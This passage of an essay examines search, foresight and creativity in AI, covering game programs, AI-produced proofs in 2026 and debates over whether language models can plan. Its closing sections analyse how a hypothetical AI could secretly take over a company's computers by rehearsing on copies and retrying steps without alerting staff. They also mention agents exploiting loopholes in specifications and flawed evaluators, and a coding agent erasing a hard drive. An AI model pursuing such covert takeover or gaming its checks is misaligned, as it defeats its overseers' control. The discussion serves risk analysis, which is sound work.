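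The enzyme result built on a suggestion from earlier researchers, who had tried one of the two ways of storing data, found that it needed slightly too many qubits, and proposed mixing it with the other. As with AlphaZero's chess and AlphaEvolve's constructions, much of the advance came from getting known ideas to work together.

Shirobokov and colleagues traced each improvement in the three scientific simulations to where its new idea arose. On average, 61% of the reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from other teams' wiki entries or proofs. A note proving that one shortcut fails stopped two proposals from other teams, much as a tree search stops exploring a line with bad results. These shares don't show how well the teams would have done without the wiki or the conferences, since the same ideas might have arisen anyway.

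People still shaped the search. Infobae reports that the researchers credit the results to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and the design of the teams. They also had to revise specifications when agents found loopholes, such as a way to exploit how one kind of gate was counted.

### Proofs from general models

OpenAI's 2026 results used much less structure around the model. On 1 August, the company released solutions to ten open problems, produced by an internal version of its model Astra. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the cost of the model's generated text at roughly $2,000. The blogger Willison (2026) interprets this as a limit for each problem and notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. An OpenAI researcher confirmed that there had been failures.

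OpenAI said of its 6 October release that an internal model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. About half were unverified at release. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of three hours of computing per solution found. The prompt told the model it was expected to solve the problem even if it was open.

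One of these results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI also released in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is NP-hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in his post "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

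Trying thousands of problems and publishing the successes is itself a form of search. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this objection to an earlier OpenAI result, which disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. The model may have succeeded because OpenAI tried it on many Erdős problems. A mathematician later reproduced the result with a publicly available model. Such selection can explain why a model solved one particular problem and not another, but not how it constructed a correct proof.

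There is also some evidence that the model did not need elaborate software around it. After OpenAI's August release, two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. They had an advantage, because people now knew the problem was solvable and worth asking about.

In a third case, the human contribution came mostly after the discovery. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network, and it uses no randomness. According to another of Aaronson's posts, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention.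 They verified, simplified and clarified the work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Human guidance is better documented for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the work took about six weeks, while IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* mentions months.

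Alpöge chose the general approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he does not yet understand all of the argument. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version of Claude he used, so the model's contribution is hard to compare with that of other systems.

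The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean community confirmed that all the files pass the checker, that the theorem is the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no unproven assumptions. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

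Confirming the statement separately matters because Lean checks only the theorem as written in code, and the code may not contain what people think it does. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluids did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably contains a valid solution.

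### Is written-out reasoning a search?

Reasoning models write long chains of text before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it, abandon it and try another. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Each word comes from the model's policy, so by the definition used for chess networks, the reasoning could count as learned habit, however long it is. But the text records which approaches have failed, and the model uses that record to choose what to try next, much as AlphaZero uses its search tree.

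*Stream of Search* (Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) showed in a small experiment that a language model can learn to search in this way. The experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, a written search might try 5 × 7 = 35, find that adding or subtracting 3 misses the target, go back, and try 3 × 5 = 15 and then 15 + 7 = 22. A model trained on such records, including the dead ends, solved more puzzles than one trained only on the correct steps. After further training, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the hand-written search programs in the study could solve.

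For large models the evidence is less direct. Deep Think's score on one set of olympiad-level proofs rose to about 90% as it used more computation. Tree search also improves with more computation, but so does independent sampling, in which the model learns nothing from earlier failures. Showing that the reasoning works as a search would require one long chain to beat separate short attempts that use the same total computation. OpenAI published a model's narration of its thinking with each of the August results, but these narrations are incomplete, so readers can't use them to count the approaches the model abandoned.

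A related dispute is whether *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, teaches it to reach new solutions or only makes it produce more often the solutions it could already reach occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave trained models and the *base models* they came from many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large.

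For example, suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem from 5% to 60% but lowers the chance for another from 1% to zero. The trained model looks much better on a single attempt. But with 500 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed at no matter how many attempts it had. Counting any correct answer as a success also has a weakness, because a model that guesses a short numerical answer hundreds of times may get it right through faulty reasoning.

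AlphaProof avoids that weakness, since Lean accepts only complete proofs. After its main training, it solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions of the network could not reach this level even with far more search, so training had extended what the system could prove. But AlphaProof learned from tree searches, which can find steps that the policy considers unlikely, whereas reasoning models learn mostly from text they generate themselves. Their training is closer to the chess experiment in which self-play without tree search mainly promoted moves the network had already ranked near the top.

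## What the cases show about foresight, creativity and plans outside games

Go players judged move 37 by its effect on the board, while philosophers and psychologists also want to know what kind of process produced it. The answer matters for AI risk too, because one argument is that a system without foresight is unlikely to come up with an equally unexpected plan in the real world.

### Three kinds of creativity

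Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, divides creativity into three kinds:

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within a *conceptual space*, an established way of thinking with its own rules, such as a style of music.
- *Transformational* creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were unthinkable before.

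*Three Types of Creativity*, a chapter by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, gives a mathematical example of each type. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which is about the possible shapes of space, was combination, because he connected the conjecture with the mathematics of flows. The classification of finite simple groups was exploration, because mathematicians spent 150 years listing every structure of a certain kind that four axioms allow. Introducing the square root of minus one was transformation, because mathematicians had to drop the assumption that a square is never negative. Du Sautoy reports Boden's view that exploration makes up 97% of human creativity, so calling a program's creativity exploratory does not belittle it.

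Boden thought AI could model all three kinds of creativity. She considered whether a computer could "really" be creative to be a philosophical question with no clear answer.

Most results in games and mathematics fit the first two kinds. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice combined familiar ideas, and AlphaTensor explored within rules that people had set. It is less clear whether AlphaGo transformed Go.

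### Ravens, crows and tree search

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists apply to animals. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a long string. A raven can reach it only by pulling up some string, standing on the slack and repeating this several times. Some ravens do this almost immediately, without practice. Researchers who credit them with insight think the birds first ran through the actions in their minds.

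Psychologists regard two abilities as central to this kind of problem solving. One is *mental scenario building*, or trying out actions in the imagination. The other is general knowledge of how things behave, which an animal can apply in new settings.

Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability. Its tree search tries moves without committing to them, rejects those that lead to losses, and can reach moves that its policy does not recommend. AlphaGo can therefore judge a move without having experienced the results of playing it.

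One weakness of the comparison is that experimenters give animals problems they have not practised, whereas AlphaGo faced new positions in a game it had played millions of times. Psychologists also define insight as finding a solution without trial and error, and tree search is trial and error inside a simulator. This second difference seems less serious, because imagining an action and rejecting it is also a kind of trial.

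A clever action does not show which process produced it, as Halina's example of a crow named Betty illustrates. In a 2002 experiment, Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like insight until biologists found that crows of her species naturally make hooked tools. Similarly, AlphaGo needed its search to find move 37, but KataGo's policy favours the move without any search, so the same move can come from scenario building in one program and habit in another.

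AlphaGo lacks the second ability. It learned only standard Go on a 19 × 19 board, with a fixed compensation of 7.5 points for White. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corner points. A human player can adjust to this rule quickly, but AlphaGo would need retraining. Changing the rules in its simulator would not be enough, because its value network would still evaluate positions by the old rules. AlphaZero also could not carry over what it learned in one game to another.

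Halina still finds a compelling case that AlphaGo was responsible for transformational creativity. Go players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo successfully played long sequences along the second line. She compares the proverbs to *functional fixedness*, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, people had to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks, and few thought of tacking up the box as a shelf.

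Whether AlphaGo transformed a conceptual space depends on whose space we mean. Halina uses Boden's definition of a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a social group knows and values, and AlphaGo certainly changed how Go players think. But in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden describes the deepest creativity as having a thought that the conceptual spaces in one's own mind had ruled out. AlphaGo does not meet that standard, because its search could always have reached move 37, even though the move was improbable under its policy. AlphaZero never learned the human conventions, so it had none to overcome. It seems more accurate to say that AlphaGo explored Go and that people transformed their ideas after seeing what it found.

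### The understanding that Budd and Scarfe find missing

Budd and Scarfe also call AlphaGo and AlphaZero exploratory. They accept move 37 as an authentic discovery that originated in AlphaGo, and they rate both programs as more creative than language models. But they think creativity depends on understanding, and that these programs understand too little.

They use "understanding" to mean a grasp of how an idea developed, which they call its *phylogeny*. Someone who knows why each part of an idea is there can extend it to new cases. A forger who can copy the Mona Lisa but can't paint a new portrait understands only the finished painting.

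Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing among variants produced by small neural networks. One series of choices led to a network that drew a skull, and changing its parameters could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. When researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the finished picture directly, the result looked almost identical, but the network's internal structure was tangled. Budd and Scarfe admit that the comparison is a little unfair, because reproducing a single picture doesn't require a network to learn anything general.

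AlphaZero does better than the copying network, in their view, because self-play gave each of its habits a history. They still see three gaps:

- Its search never looks at similar positions in which the winning plan would fail, so it lacks *counterfactual* understanding of why the plan works.
- Go programs of this kind lose to strange attacks such as the ring.
- It could not play chess with one rule changed unless someone retrained it, while the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could adapt instantly.

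The first point is only partly convincing. AlphaZero's search may not visit those similar positions, but its training included many of them. It correctly distinguished the position with a black pawn on h6, where its queen sacrifice works, from the one with the pawn on h7, where the sacrifice fails. But a single stone that completed a ring was enough to make a Go program wrong about which side was winning. These programs respond to the right details in familiar kinds of position but can miss them elsewhere.

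That is a good reason to distrust the programs in unfamiliar positions, but weaker evidence that they lack something needed for creativity, because a flaw in how a program judges rings of stones does not make its discoveries elsewhere less original. Budd and Scarfe themselves acknowledge that deep understanding may not matter for performance on a fixed task.

Budd and Scarfe's view of language models has held up less well. In January 2026 they agreed with the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that reasoning models had produced nothing profound that mathematicians did not already know, but the proofs that followed later that year have made this judgement out of date. Either the models understand more than Budd and Scarfe thought, or major discoveries require less understanding than they assumed.

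### The argument from habit to safety

The argument about AI risk has three premises:

1. An unprecedented, high-stakes plan requires simulating its consequences, because there is no earlier attempt to copy and no room for a failed one.
2. Language models choose what to do from learned habit.
3. Learned habit does not simulate consequences.

The conclusion is that language models are unlikely to produce such a plan. It depends on the third premise, which often goes unstated.

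Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, defends something close to all three. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) describes two ways to build an AI agent. A *System 1* agent goes straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict what the action will do. A *System 2* agent uses a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions, to search for actions that accomplish its task. LeCun classifies agents based on language models as System 1.

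Millidge (2022) draws the clearest link to safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. *Direct optimisation* means searching for the best action each time a choice is needed. *Amortised optimisation* means learning from many solved cases, then answering new ones with little computation. Given enough computing power, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour. An amortised one should mostly stay close to its training data, so Millidge considers it likely to be much safer. He also expects advanced AI to combine the two, as AlphaGo did.

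Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that impressive achievements do not happen by chance, so an AI system must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks that in practice it can only do this by searching for actions that achieve its objective or by imitating people. He believes that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not.

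Byrnes expects developers to keep going until they build systems that search for outcomes with full power, and he expects those systems to be disastrous unless someone first finds a way to make them safe. LeCun, by contrast, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In 2024 he dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, and TechSpot reported that he listed planning among the things language models lack.

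But LeCun does not think language models are safe. At the lecture where he presented his two kinds of agent, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In an interview covered by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he calls them inherently unsafe and mentions a coding agent that mistakenly erased a hard drive. So even if the argument is sound, it covers only harm that requires a clever plan, and a system with no foresight can still cause a serious accident.

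LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about what happens when developers add foresight. LeCun wants AI to search for actions that meet a goal while obeying built-in safety constraints. He concedes that the goal may be badly designed or the world model inaccurate, but thinks engineers could find and fix such errors. Byrnes thinks ruthlessness comes from searching for outcomes, because the search uses any means that works. AlphaEvolve's tendency to exploit flawed evaluators gives his worry some support.

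### How much the game cases support it

Hassabis and Manyika discuss which problems suit today's AI methods, and Hassabis gives three conditions. The problem should have a huge space of combinations and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. There should also be enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator, which may itself be learned, to generate more.

The table applies these conditions to Go, AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures, and a hypothetical AI system's plan to take control of a company's computers without the staff noticing.

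| Condition | Go | Protein structures | Secretly taking over a company's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge space of combinations | About 10^170 positions | About 10^300 possible shapes for an average protein | Many possible sequences of actions |
| Data or a simulator | Exact rules and unlimited self-play | About 150,000 known structures | Copies of the software for testing, but nothing exact for how staff will react |
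| Clear objective | Winning | The protein's actual shape | Access is easy to check; staying unnoticed is not |

Another advantage of self-play is that failure does no harm. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. At one real-world attempt per day, the same amount of practice would take about 13,400 years. The takeover plan might allow only one attempt, because staff who discovered a failed one would change their defences.

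Planning outside games is therefore much harder, even for a system built to search. Millidge notes that direct optimisation works very well in narrow, known domains such as board games but struggles with vast numbers of possible actions, chance and hidden information. The takeover plan involves all three. Bad value estimates also make planning harder, even with an exact simulator. KataGo had one and still misjudged rings of stones.

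These cases do not prove that a new plan requires foresight. Kauers and Moosbauer's random walks found new ways to multiply matrices without predicting anything. Trying many things and checking the results can replace foresight when failures do little harm. Support for the first premise therefore comes from the plan's high stakes, since novelty alone is not enough.

### Four replies

One reply to the first premise is that a system may not need to simulate a plan's consequences when it acts if it learned from simulations during training. Budd and Scarfe describe AlphaZero's training this way, as distilling reasoning into intuition. KataGo's preference for move 37 is an example, and chess networks can play well without any search.

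The same evidence counts against the third premise, because Leela's network seems to look several moves ahead within a single pass. Millidge thinks training could build a search inside a network, but that a fixed number of layers makes a powerful search difficult.

This reply works for plans that resemble what the system has practised, even if no person has seen them. It is weaker for plans of a new kind, because training would have produced no similar searches to learn from. KataGo's learned habits failed against rings for that reason. Developers could widen the range of plans a language model has practised by training it on realistic tasks and rewarding good outcomes. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that models already increasingly learn this way, so imitation may no longer explain most of what they can do. Byrnes still attributes nearly all of their ability to imitation.

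Another reply to the third premise is that a system can learn its own simulator. MuZero did this for board games and Atari. According to 鉅亨網, LeWorldModel, a small world model with 15 million parameters, succeeded in 96% of attempts at control tasks such as pushing an object into place. Both systems show that foresight is possible without being given exact rules, but neither is a language model.

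LeCun denies that language models have learned anything similar. He thinks a model describing the consequences of an action is repeating patterns from its training text, and that its written reasoning compares how plans sound rather than working out how each would change the world. For example, he says many models recommend walking to a car wash 100 metres away, even though the car has to get there too.

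Such mistakes show that a model's predictions are unreliable, but they don't show that it makes no predictions. In mathematics there is little difference between words and consequences, because the text of a proof contains everything that matters. The 2026 proofs therefore show that written reasoning can explore consequences, at least in mathematics. They don't refute LeCun's view of the physical world, since he accepts that language models can handle mathematics and code directly.

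Prediction errors also build up over a long plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a plan right only 36% of the time. Learned simulators undermine the claim that habit can never include foresight, but they give little reason to expect accurate predictions of many people's behavior over several months.

The second premise is harder to defend when a language model can call other programs, because the whole system need not act from habit even if the model does. In LLM-Modulo, a framework from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, a language model proposes plans, outside programs test them, and the model revises them in response. Budd and Scarfe give an example from 2024, when the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs to solve abstract visual puzzles. A computer ran each program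 on the puzzle's worked examples to check its answers. The method solved 50% of a public set of these puzzles.

LeCun objects that tools add abilities from outside without changing the model's own understanding. He may be right, but the risk is the same whether the foresight comes from the model or from a program it runs. This reply holds wherever a good simulator or test exists. In the takeover example, the system could rehearse its attack on copies of the software, but it would have no reliable way to test how the staff would respond.

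A new plan can consist of familiar steps, and nobody has to foresee the whole plan. Players would individually recognise the moves in AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, for example. Outside games, an agent can take one step, look at the result and then choose the next.

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of completing a ten-step plan without a mistake. If it can notice each failure and make up to three independent attempts at every step, its chance of completing the plan rises to 92%. This doesn't require better foresight, but the failures have to be harmless.

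It also needs a way to tell whether a step has brought it closer to the goal. In a comment, Byrnes imagines language models working in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. They would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks their errors would accumulate unless they selected ideas by their results. A ten-step plan is much less demanding, especially if each step has an obvious result, such as access to another computer.

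For plans like that, the first premise is too strong. It holds best for steps the agent can't retry, such as an action that would alert the staff if it failed. A plan may contain only one or two such steps, and the agent would need foresight for them even if habit and feedback were enough for the rest.
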